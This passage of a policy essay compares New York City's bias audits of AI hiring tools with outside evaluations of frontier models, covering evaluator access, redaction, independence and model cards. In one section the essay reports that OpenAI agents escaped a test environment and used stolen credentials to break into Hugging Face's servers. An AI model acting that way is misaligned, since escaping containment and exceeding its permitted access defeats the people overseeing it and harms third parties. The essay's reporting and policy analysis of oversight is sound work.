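Part of the explanation is that the rules leave auditors or standards bodies to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it, as Cen and Alur (2024) note in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*. But audit providers interviewed by Groves and colleagues described trouble getting the data they needed, and worried that bad actors would use the loose rules to cherry-pick, according to Gerchick and colleagues' summary. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, also list data requirements and data reliability among the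 law's problems. They work for Eticas, an audit firm that built software to run the required tests.

Gerchick and colleagues recommend giving auditors more access, possibly de facto white-box access, which could help them find out why a tool favours one group. More access would do little about pooled records or invented scores, and nothing about applicants whose race or sex nobody recorded.

### Applicants missing from the calculation

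In 83% of the audits, race or sex was missing for some applicants, and in several it was missing for a large majority. The auditor must state how many applicants have missing information, but leaves them out of the impact ratio. The department does not let auditors guess the missing information, for instance from names.

Suppose a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The published ratio is 0.45/0.5 = 0.9. Another 20 applicants did not state their sex. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues imagine that all the missing people belong to one group. If that group has $n$ known applicants, $s$ of them selected, and $x$ people are missing, its true selection rate lies between

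$$\frac{s}{n+x}\quad\text{and}\quad\frac{s+x}{n+x}$$

The women's rate would then be 45/120 = 0.375 if the tool rejected all 20, and 65/120 = 0.54 if it advanced them all. Dividing by the men's rate of 0.5 gives a ratio between 0.75 and 1.08. The actual ratio could therefore be below the four-fifths threshold, even though the published one is 0.9.

With this method, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8. Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. When they instead assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of race and sex as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Neither figure is an estimate of how many ratios were actually below 0.8.

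When a lot of data is missing, though, it can lower the ratio substantially even without extreme assumptions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women left the question blank, and the tool advanced 50 of these men and 30 of these women. Adding them to the known applicants gives 100 of 200 men and 75 of 200 women, and the ratio falls from 0.9 to 0.75.

Employers usually know whether the tool advanced the people who left the question blank. Gerchick and colleagues therefore want auditors to publish a selection rate for that group too, which would at least show whether its members fared differently from everyone else. Capability evaluators don't have to deal with people leaving such a question blank.

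### Employers who decide that the law does not cover them

An earlier study by Wright and colleagues had found even fewer audits. According to Gerchick and colleagues, its systematic search identified 13 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Wright and colleagues called the situation "null compliance". Outsiders can't tell whether an employer with no published audit is breaking the law, has no covered tool, or has decided that the law doesn't cover its tool because its recruiters give enough weight to other factors.

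Employers have an incentive to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. Publishing a low ratio gives a rejected applicant's lawyer a starting point for a case, while an employer that publishes nothing risks a penalty only if the department investigates how its recruiters use the software. Groves and colleagues' study of the public comments on the draft rules found that industry lobbying had shaped the definition of a covered tool.

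Even employers that published an audit did not reliably publish another. Of the 25 reports from 2023 that Gerchick and colleagues found, only 13 were followed by a new report in 2024. Some of the other employers may have stopped using the tool, and others may have published new reports that were hard to find.

### Enforcement by complaint

The city gave enforcement to its consumer and labour agency. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, Mayuga (2025) told the City Council that the agency was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law. The agency had worked with the city's technology office on the rules, held roundtables and taken an "education-first" approach. It had not received many complaints.

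The department received two complaints in the two years to June 2025, according to Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026), which cites a December 2025 audit of the department by the New York State Comptroller. To test whether complaints would get through, the Comptroller's staff called 311, the city's public hotline, with questions about hiring tools. Three-quarters of the calls never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). On one call, the hotline told the tester to take the complaint to the employer supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. An applicant whom the employer never told about the software wouldn't know to call. The low number of complaints is therefore poor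 evidence that employers were complying.

The State Comptroller's staff also checked the department's reviews. The department had looked at 32 companies with published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations at the same companies, involving audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. According to DLA Piper, the department had not used its enforcement workbook or consulted the technology office.

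Nobody has ruled on the 17 potential violations, and some may be defensible. But Gerchick and colleagues found easily spotted mistakes in the published audits, including tables in which a group's selection rate did not equal the number selected divided by the number who applied. All 32 companies had published something, so the comparison probably makes employers as a whole look better than they are.

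In its reply, the department said it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and blamed limited resources for its reliance on complaints. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, Timko and Schmidt write. It promised to track complaints properly, train staff, get technical help and monitor whether employers renew their audits each year. But it declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up ways of finding violations without them. This leaves the biggest gap open, because an employer that quietly decides it is exempt publishes no audit for the department to review and may never prompt a complaint. (Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these audits and would benefit from stricter enforcement.)

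Enforcement may become tougher under Sam Levine, who took over the department around the start of 2026 and previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. Levine (2026), in *Testimony of Commissioner Samuel A.A. Levine*, told the council in May that the department was authorised to have 561 staff, its highest number ever, but had filled only 409 of those posts. He listed cases against delivery apps, fast-food franchisees, employment agencies and a used-car dealer, but described none of them as a Local Law 144 case. He said the first new posts would go towards implementing major new laws.

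By the autumn, AI had become a clearer priority. Levine's strategy for AI emphasised enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*. In November, WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) named algorithmic decisions as one of the department's main areas of scrutiny and advised companies to list their hiring tools. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees. A bill that Council Member Julie Won introduced in May would create an office of AI oversight inside the department. The office would take complaints and recommend enforcement, but could not impose penalties.

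### Faults that another audit law could repeat

Employers can exempt themselves from Local Law 144 because it depends on how much weight a recruiter gives a score, which leaves no public trace. This fault has little to do with bias, and a bias law could have a plainer trigger, such as any use of software that scores applicants. The EU and California laws on frontier models rely largely on the number of computing operations used in training. Outsiders may still need the developer's help to learn that number, but it is harder to dispute. A frontier law that applied only to "significantly more capable" models would let developers exempt themselves as employers do in New York. A similar issue arises within the city's government, which relies on its agencies to self-report which AI tools they use, according to Route Fifty's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC’s AI governance* (2026).

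New York's law sets no pass mark, and the subject of the audits partly justifies that. An employer may have a lawful reason for a low ratio, so the council had good grounds not to ban every tool below 0.8. But it could have required a lesser response, such as a published explanation or a second test, and it didn't. New York could borrow from California's SB 53, which holds large frontier developers to what they publish about their own thresholds, and make employers state in advance what ratio would lead them to investigate. The two laws would then share a design but differ in their thresholds and the responses they require.

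Without an official standard, some auditors have set their own. One declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data was missing for the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

There is no central archive of the audits. An employer must keep its summary online for only six months after it last uses the tool, and the department's page *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* links to a complaint form but not to any collection of audits. Gerchick's team of six spent hundreds of hours finding and processing the reports. Employers and auditors often overwrote the old audit by posting the new year's at the same web address, and one report disappeared before the researchers had saved a copy. The researchers recommend that employers file every audit with the regulator, which would publish them together.

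A filing requirement would work just as well for dangerous-capability evaluations. Less of the archive could be public, because a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen might reveal hazardous information, which selection rates do not.

The rule disqualifies auditors who helped to build or use the tool, work for the employer or vendor, or have a financial interest in either. But it lets the employer or vendor choose and pay the auditor, and the department does not approve auditors. A member of the public objected to this before the rule was final, in a comment on the department's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)*, arguing that auditors are themselves an industry, might favour large clients, and should have to follow rules as financial auditors do.

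Bias auditors and evaluators of dangerous capabilities both face this conflict of interest, though the pressure may take a different form. Gerchick and colleagues counted 11 firms doing bias audits, so an employer dissatisfied with one can hire another. A capability evaluator may depend less on the fee than on the developer's willingness to supply a helpful-only model next time. Licensing or accreditation could keep out incompetent auditors in both fields, but the company being examined would still choose among the approved ones unless the law gave that choice to someone else.

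## What access outside evaluators of frontier models have had

New York's law requires an employer to commission an audit, but no American state requires a frontier developer to let in outside evaluators. Evaluators have therefore had only the access that developers chose to allow. Developers have given much more access since 2025, mainly to a few organisations, and have usually kept some control over what those organisations publish.

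### What developers hand over

Most of the public record concerns three evaluators. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a Californian nonprofit that began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center. Apollo Research specialises in testing whether models deceive people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the British government but tests models by agreement with their developers.

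Outside evaluators have often had little time. According to Charnock and colleagues' survey of reports published by developers and evaluators, Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. The survey's authors say that even with three weeks, evaluators can often find only obvious weaknesses. In the network break-in example, a team might spend most of a week getting the model to work with the command line, and then have to report the 1% success rate from the clumsy set-up.

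Evaluators have mostly had black-box access, sometimes with the model's chain of thought (the reasoning it writes before answering). AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, have had more access. OpenAI and Anthropic gave them several versions of the filters that block dangerous requests, along with details such as the filters' scores and known weaknesses. As of January 2026, Charnock and colleagues had found no outside evaluator with white-box access to a closed model.

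The internal information that developers share has varied even more. In 2025 OpenAI told METR that METR's findings did not contradict its own results, which is much less useful than seeing those results. Anthropic has gone further, sharing both the redacted and unredacted drafts for METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025). In early 2026 it also shared an unredacted report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, according to METR (2026). Another Anthropic report, on the risk of its models automating research, relied on internal test suites, internal monitoring and a survey of how staff used the model. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that METR had seen some of this evidence through other joint work.

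Anthropic cited the staff survey in arguing that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low. METR (2026) found that the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to show much. It also found that Anthropic's summary had counted a missing answer as a "no", which someone with only the summary would probably have missed. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests.

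Developers can also decline to submit a model for testing. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had not submitted its latest model to a British institute for testing, which raised fears in Britain that only Washington would review frontier models. In a written answer of 3 December, the minister Chris Elmore said that AISI has strong relationships with developers, including Anthropic, and "continues to test the world's most capable models" before deployment (UK Parliament, *USA*, 2026). Elmore did not say that AISI tests every such model, so both accounts can be true.

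### Who controls publication

METR's agreements show how the terms have changed.

| METR's work | Access | The developer's control over publication |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5, 2025 | The model's reasoning, written assurances from OpenAI | Review and approval of the report |
| Pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, February to March 2026 | Each company's most capable internal models with their reasoning, plus information on internal use and monitoring | Redaction of its own information and a right to leave silently, but no veto over the report |
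| Assessment of Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Internal data, staff interviews, a private version of a risk report | Redaction of any non-public information, which METR could disclose |

The GPT-5 redactions seem to have been minor. In an online comment, METR's Lucas Sato listed them as details of a checklist of assurances, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning, and some context about an interim report. He said none affected the conclusions.

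The pilot gave METR more editorial freedom, but a company could withdraw without anyone outside knowing, at any point before it approved the use of its non-public information. This was a serious weakness, because a company that expected an embarrassing result could leave unnoticed. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* openly acknowledges this. It also says that METR needs good working relationships with companies, and that this influenced which redactions it contested. METR sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

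### The EU code's "appropriate" access

Europe's Code of Practice for general-purpose models goes further than American law. A developer that signs it generally has to bring in qualified independent evaluators before releasing a model with systemic risk, unless the model is similarly safe to one already assessed or the developer has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The evaluators must get "appropriate" access, information and time. For most risks and methods, the Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate, about four times what Apollo and AISI had with Claude Sonnet 4.5. After release, developers must also let some outside evaluators use the version with the fewest safeguards and see its chain of thought.

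The Code doesn't specify what access is appropriate. It allows for "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods. Charnock and colleagues propose an access level to match each of these:

- AL1, for best practice, is black-box access that includes a helpful-only model and the ability to switch filters off. Evaluators also get the model's standing instructions, a general account of its training data and safeguards, and 20 business days.
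- AL2, for the state of the art, adds fine-tuning, the probabilities of possible next words, and a detailed description of the developer's own tests.
- AL3, for more innovative methods, adds full access to the model's internal signals, complete internal test reports, a breakdown of the training data, and more than 20 business days.

(Casper and colleagues had classed fine-tuning as white-box access. Charnock and colleagues class ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box, so the same label can mean different things in the two papers.)

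Charnock and colleagues think that frontier developers could offer AL2 today without much security risk. They suggest AL1 for minor updates and AL3 for models that are a large step up in ability. The levels would make negotiations easier, because an evaluator could ask for AL2 and both sides would know roughly what that meant. But the lower two levels depend heavily on what companies have already agreed to provide, so "best practice" stays low if companies offer little.

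The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act also provides for compulsory access. Under Article 92, the European Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate it. One permitted purpose is to investigate systemic risks, which by the Act's definition can include large-scale discrimination. On paper, this power is equally available for bias audits and dangerous-capability evaluations, but an outside group can use it only if the Commission appoints that group.

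### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

The deepest access on public record went to METR in the second half of 2026, when it studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR staff equivalent to about two and a half full-time people worked on this from 12 August to 29 October. That is about 28 person-weeks, which a team with five days before a release could not match. METR held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

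METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. An index of test scores gave 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8, but other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The conclusion therefore depends a good deal on METR's judgment of the other evidence.

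Readers can't see much of that evidence. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of what METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so because the information could speed up other developers. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, and it included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. The nearest equivalent in New York would be an auditor who published an impact ratio but had to leave out the numbers of applicants behind it.

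METR's access to the private version of an Anthropic risk report still affected what the public learned. In the public version, published in August, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version, which Brinsa (2026) describes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, gave a central estimate just below 2 and treated a figure above 2 as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

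On 27 November, Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons business committee, requested the unredacted report. Anthropic's Pip White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, refused on 4 December because the material was commercially sensitive. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". In a letter with the same date and title, Byrne (2026) asked for a copy in confidence by 11 December, arguing that a good reason not to publish something isn't a reason to keep it from a committee. He seems right, since Anthropic had already shown the material to METR and could hardly argue that no outsider may see it. It might reasonably worry, though, about how securely a committee would store it.

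Security is a concern for evaluators too. METR (2026) reported that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an exposed connection. METR believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

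### How independent METR is

In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised evaluators such as METR continuing access like an employee's. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) replied that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and that Anthropic could take away any authority METR has. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges pointed out that such ties could disqualify an accountant from auditing a company's books.

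METR's reviews are evidence against the stronger form of this criticism. METR said that one Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion and that another might have understated how fast research was moving. An evaluator under Anthropic's control would probably have been gentler. But Gyges is right that METR lacks authority, since it can't require Anthropic to answer a question or to let it return next year. METR's home page also lists five large AI companies that have given it access and model use.

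Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) announced that employee-like access had begun. Under its criteria, evaluators should hold no equity in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and Accenture, a consulting firm that announced a business partnership with Anthropic in December 2025. The partnership probably doesn't make such a large firm dependent on Anthropic, but a stricter rule on independence would have to address ties of this kind.

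### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on staff willing to talk to them. In July 2026 a group of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into the servers of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate, and METR published a detailed report in late August.

On 1 October the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *Fired OpenAI Safety Researchers Deny Wrongdoing* (2026). The researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, published a letter on 8 October denying that they had mishandled sensitive information, and OpenAI responded the next day.

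ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports both sides' accounts of the dismissals. OpenAI says an investigation found that the researchers broke clear policies on sensitive information, and that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". Korbak says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR. He says talking to METR was his job and that he got no further details. According to the letter, Balesni worked with other companies on keeping AI systems open to monitoring, and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety above its near-term interests.

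These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Korbak may have had permission to talk to METR and still have told it something that OpenAI considered off limits. OpenAI has not said publicly what that was, so outsiders can't judge whether the rule was clear or the punishment fair.

The letter also warned that the company's statements about the dismissals had discouraged staff from speaking freely about safety. Even if OpenAI's account is right, its statements could harm evaluations, because employees who aren't sure what they may tell an evaluator will probably say less. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint a liaison to manage communication with evaluators. A liaison would make it clearer who may share what, but could also keep evaluators away from the people who know most. Written rules for staff, agreed with the evaluator before the work starts, would help more.

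### A proposal for auditing whole companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want to replace these one-off arrangements with an auditing profession. They define an audit as a review in which outsiders with deep access to non-public information verify a developer's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with relevant standards. Auditors would examine the whole company, including its unreleased models, computer security and decision-making.

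They define four AI Assurance Levels, which describe how much confidence a reader can have in an audit:

- AAL-1 is the best of current practice. The auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mainly draw conclusions about a particular system.
- AAL-2 requires more non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader look at the company. The paper recommends it as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
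- AAL-3 goes further in the same direction, but is not yet feasible.
- AAL-4 isn't feasible yet either. At this level an auditor could rule out significant deception by the company.

METR's work at Anthropic looks closer to AAL-2 than to AAL-1 in the evidence METR saw, although it covered only one kind of risk.

The audits Brundage and colleagues propose would cover four categories of risk: deliberate misuse, such as cyberattacks; unintended behaviour that harms users or others; theft of models or user data; and social effects, such as addiction to AI. Discrimination is not one of the four. It could fall under unintended behaviour, since a hiring model that rejects more women than men harms people. Auditors would also compare the company's practices with applicable regulations, which may include discrimination law. But an auditor who left discrimination out could reasonably claim to have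 covered all four categories, so Brundage and colleagues should name it if they want it included.

They propose accrediting auditors through tiered certificates, with endorsements for particular specialities. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" could withdraw accreditation. It would be modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the firms that audit American public companies. California could adopt specialist endorsements when it writes its criteria under SB 813, so that buyers could tell bias auditors from capability evaluators.

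The paper calls for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors that would make them less dependent on the companies they examine. It also recommends disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms so that companies can't shop around for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers. These measures aren't specific to dangerous capabilities, and they would all help with the conflict of interest in New York.

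Some of the paper's authors work for organisations that would gain from more auditing, including METR, Apollo Research, UL Solutions, which tests products and sells certification, and the AI Underwriting Company, which sells insurance for AI. These authors have a stake in how much auditing is thought necessary, though that doesn't make their arguments wrong.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, has a more basic objection. She thinks it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing" for the risk of losing control of AI, because there are no settled methods for measuring it and companies don't make standardised claims that an auditor could check. She would rather see the evidence made public so that others can work out the methods. Bias auditors have an advantage here because, although the impact ratio has many faults, two competent auditors with the same complete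 records should get the same number.

### The White House Accord

Companies in the United States have already made a looser commitment to outside auditing. They signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on 29 September 2026 ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI). According to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (Reuters, 2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

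The companies will therefore hire auditors a month before those standards are due. Until then, auditors can use only the company's own policies or standards from elsewhere. Anthropic says it has pledged to partner with "independent external auditors or evaluators", a phrase that would cover both METR and Accenture. There is no federal licence for these auditors, and California's criteria under SB 813 aren't due until 2028.

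The commitments are voluntary, so the Accord itself imposes no fine on a company that misses a date or hires a weak auditor. The nearest thing to a penalty is probably the deception case the FTC might have against a company that advertised an independent audit it never had.

"Internal controls" could include controls against discrimination. The January standards may well leave these out, since the same administration criticised Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. If so, the Accord will create a market for auditors of frontier developers but no work on bias.

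### What a bias auditor could reuse

A bias auditor could use some of these arrangements as they are when the question is about the model itself. A secure room, like a secure enclave, serves both kinds of test unchanged. So does a research interface that shows the probability of each possible answer. Suppose a model says yes to a certain CV 52% of the time when it has a man's name and 48% when it has a woman's. By the formula used earlier for the hiring tool, an auditor who sees only the answers would need about 2,450 for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. An auditor who sees the probabilities could read off both figures after one query each. (This works only if the model answers at once, without reasoning first, and the auditor would still need to test many CVs.)

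The helpful-only model is less useful, because nobody uses it to hire people.

Bias auditors and dangerous-capability evaluators can both promise to protect trade secrets, and many of their confidentiality clauses could be identical. But a bias auditor also has to protect applicants' personal data and needs a guaranteed right to publish selection rates. A redaction right as broad as Anthropic's would let an employer remove those rates, which are the audit's main result.

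Both kinds of evaluation can also use a liaison, but for a bias audit that person would often have to work at the employer rather than the developer. The developer's staff can explain how they trained the model, but someone at the employer has to explain which jobs the tool screened for and what happened after it produced a score.

The biggest gap is in hiring data. Even with AL3 access to a frontier model, an auditor would not learn who applied for a job, what sex or race they were, or whom the employer interviewed. The developer may have some of the text that passed through its model, but the employer has the outcomes. Access to the developer therefore cannot replace access to the employer for this part of a bias audit, which has a separate verdict.

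The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 comes closer to what bias auditors need. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Under Article 40, researchers can apply to a national regulator for a platform's non-public data to study systemic risks, which include harm to the right to non-discrimination. The regulator checks that the researchers belong to a research organisation, are independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding and can keep the data secure. If it approves the application, it can require the platform to provide the data. The platform has 15 days to object that it lacks the data or that sharing them would endanger security or trade secrets, and if it objects, it must propose an alternative.

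LinkedIn is one of these platforms. An approved researcher could request data on how often it showed a job advert to men and to women, without relying on LinkedIn's voluntary cooperation. The researcher must also commit to publishing the results free of charge, which is nearly the opposite of METR's terms with Anthropic. The Commission has begun enforcing at least the Act's separate rule on publicly accessible data. In December 2025 it fined the social network X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to such data.

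The Act gives researchers no right to an employer's hiring records, because an employer isn't a platform. It also doesn't entitle them to an unreleased frontier model. Its procedure, in which a regulator chooses who gets access and rules on the company's objections, could still serve as a pattern for both. Lawmakers would have to extend it to employers for bias audits and to developers for dangerous-capability evaluations. For the evaluations, they would also need to relax the duty to publish where the results could help someone build a weapon.

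## What developers publish about bias and about dangerous capabilities

Few outsiders have had access like METR's. Most employers, researchers and journalists know only what is in the document a developer publishes with a model. These documents began as short reports on how well a model works for different groups of people, but the longest ones now deal mainly with dangerous capabilities, misbehaviour and safeguards.

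### One or two pages, with results by group

*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), written mostly by people at Google, proposed that developers publish a "model card" of one or two pages with each model they release. The paper was a response to cases like those documented in *Gender Shades*, in which the public learned about a system's errors only after companies had put it to use. Timnit Gebru worked on both papers.

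The central part of the card gives results for each group and for combinations of groups. Suppose a program that detects smiles makes these errors on 100 photographs of each kind:

| | Men | Women |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Younger | 16 | 4 |
| Older | 4 | 16 |

The error rate is 10% for men, women, younger people and older people, so a card that listed only those four figures would show no difference. Yet the program fails older women four times as often as younger women. Mitchell and colleagues give a legal example of the same problem, a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors. The judges reasoned that a company that hired many women and many Black people could not have discriminated against Black women. But the women it hired as secretaries were white, and the Black people it hired for factory work were men.

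The rest of the card covers who made the model, what they intended it for, which uses to avoid, how they tested it and what its limits are. The researchers compared the list of unsuitable uses to the warning labels on toys. They did not expect companies to reveal proprietary training methods, and they accepted that describing the training data might be impossible.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" included two sample cards, one for a smile detector and one for a detector of toxic comments. Each detector does one task, and a person can usually tell whether it classified an input correctly, so an error rate for each group is easy to define. Chatbots are used for many tasks, so a developer has to pick one before comparing groups. That justifies including fewer results by group in later cards, but not omitting them altogether. Karvonen and Marks picked one task, screening CVs, and found racial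 gaps in three commercial models.

### From model card to system card

A system card covers more than a model card, because a product's behaviour also depends on the filters and instructions around the model. The card OpenAI released with GPT-4 in March 2023 had one section on harms to social groups and another on weapons. Some later cards have a narrower focus. xAI's *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025) mainly covers two categories of risk, malicious use and loss of control.

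OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on 3 September, still describes test conditions and limits, two practices that have survived from 2018. OpenAI ran its tests of harmful requests without the product's other safeguards and chose difficult conversations, so the error rates are not those of ordinary use. A note added six days after release warns that the absence of failures in the alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable elsewhere. Describing intended use has also survived, at least as a promise. According to Fortune (2025), Google committed in Seoul in May 2024 to publishing its models' limitations and their appropriate and inappropriate uses, along with information about its risk assessments.

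In the 2018 proposal, a "decision threshold" was a setting of the model, such as the score above which a comment counts as toxic. OpenAI now uses "threshold" to mean a level of danger. GPT-6 Astra is its first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, a model at that level can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

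Because of that finding, OpenAI describes safeguards that a smile detector did not need. The company encrypted copies of the model, restricted access to them, and set up monitoring that alerts staff who can stop a job.

The third addition is findings from outsiders. The card has sections on alignment tests by AISI and Apollo Research, and another on AISI's tests of how easily people can monitor the model. In 2018 the developer was expected to do the testing, and outsiders published their criticism elsewhere.

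OpenAI also keeps a change log. On 22 September, for instance, it corrected scores on a health test that it had run with the wrong settings. New York employers who overwrite last year's bias audit could keep the same kind of log.

### Counts of what developers report

In the largest survey of reporting on bias, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) examined the reports that developers released with 186 models, plus 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. They scored each on its coverage of seven social effects, including bias, unequal performance, privacy and environmental impact. A score of 0 meant no evaluation, 1 a vague mention, 2 a concrete result with little explanation of the method, and 3 enough detail to understand the result in context.

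Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the researchers selected the two groups of documents differently. They found most outside papers by searching for evaluations of these topics, so a paper that evaluated none of them would rarely have entered the sample. They included a developer's release report whether or not it mentioned bias. The comparison therefore shows that existing outside work is much more detailed than the typical developer's report, but not how often outsiders examine a given model. Outsiders also tend to choose popular models.

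The study is better evidence on changes over time, because it applied the same scale to all 186 release reports. Weighting its quarterly averages by the number of models gives these yearly figures:

| | 2023 | 2024 | First three quarters of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 38 | 74 | 47 |
| Bias, stereotypes and representational harm | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Unequal performance between groups | 0.61 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

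The bias score dropped from 0.91 in the first half of 2024 to 0.45 over the next five quarters. It was still uneven, rising from 0.32 in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.09 in the third, when only 11 models came out. New developers who had never reported much could explain some of the drop, but not all of it, because Reuel and colleagues also found declines within companies. Meta reported in detail on bias in its early Llama models but only vaguely in its most recent release, and Google and Anthropic showed similar trends.

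Reporting on "unequal performance", the second line of the table, was poor throughout but did not decline. New York's audits and *Gender Shades* measured something closer to this than to stereotypes.

The researchers also interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One, at a for-profit company, said that bias was "not a priority right now" and mentioned the political climate. The same person said that evaluations are often run only if they help sell the product, affect business metrics or are required by regulation. Others thought companies gave more attention to toxic content because it embarrasses them more. Ten interviews can't show how common these attitudes are, but they make it less likely that the decline is just an accident of the sample.

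None of this shows that reporting on dangerous capabilities displaced reporting on bias. Reuel and colleagues didn't score reporting on dangerous capabilities, and they left out joint evaluations with AISI, METR and Apollo because these mostly covered other subjects, such as biosecurity.

Scores on a broader measure of transparency also fell. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators, from training data to effects on the economy. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. IBM scored 95 that year, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14. Part of the fall may come from the 2025 edition's new indicators and its addition of companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek. But the new companies don't explain all of it, because companies already in the index also lost points. OpenAI lost 14, Meta 29 and Mistral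 37, while Amazon, Anthropic and Google lost 2 to 6 each.

Companies tended to publish results on capabilities and risks, but Wan and colleagues found them weaker on explaining their methods, letting others reproduce the results and involving outsiders. No company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. Such overlap skews the two kinds of evaluation in opposite directions. Training on the solutions to a hacking test will make a model look more dangerous than it is, which at least errs on the side of caution, while training on the answers to BBQ, the public test of stereotypes, will make it look less biased than it is.

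### OpenAI's and Anthropic's cards in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI published a card for GPT-5.6 with a section called "Bias Evaluations". It contained one test, First-Person Fairness, which checks whether a chatbot's answers change with the user's name. The whole section fitted on page 32, with room left for the start of the section on dangerous capabilities. In September's card for GPT-6 Astra, none of the nine sections before the one on dangerous capabilities is devoted to bias. (OpenAI did test the model's responses to hateful requests that include images, but that isn't a comparison between groups.)

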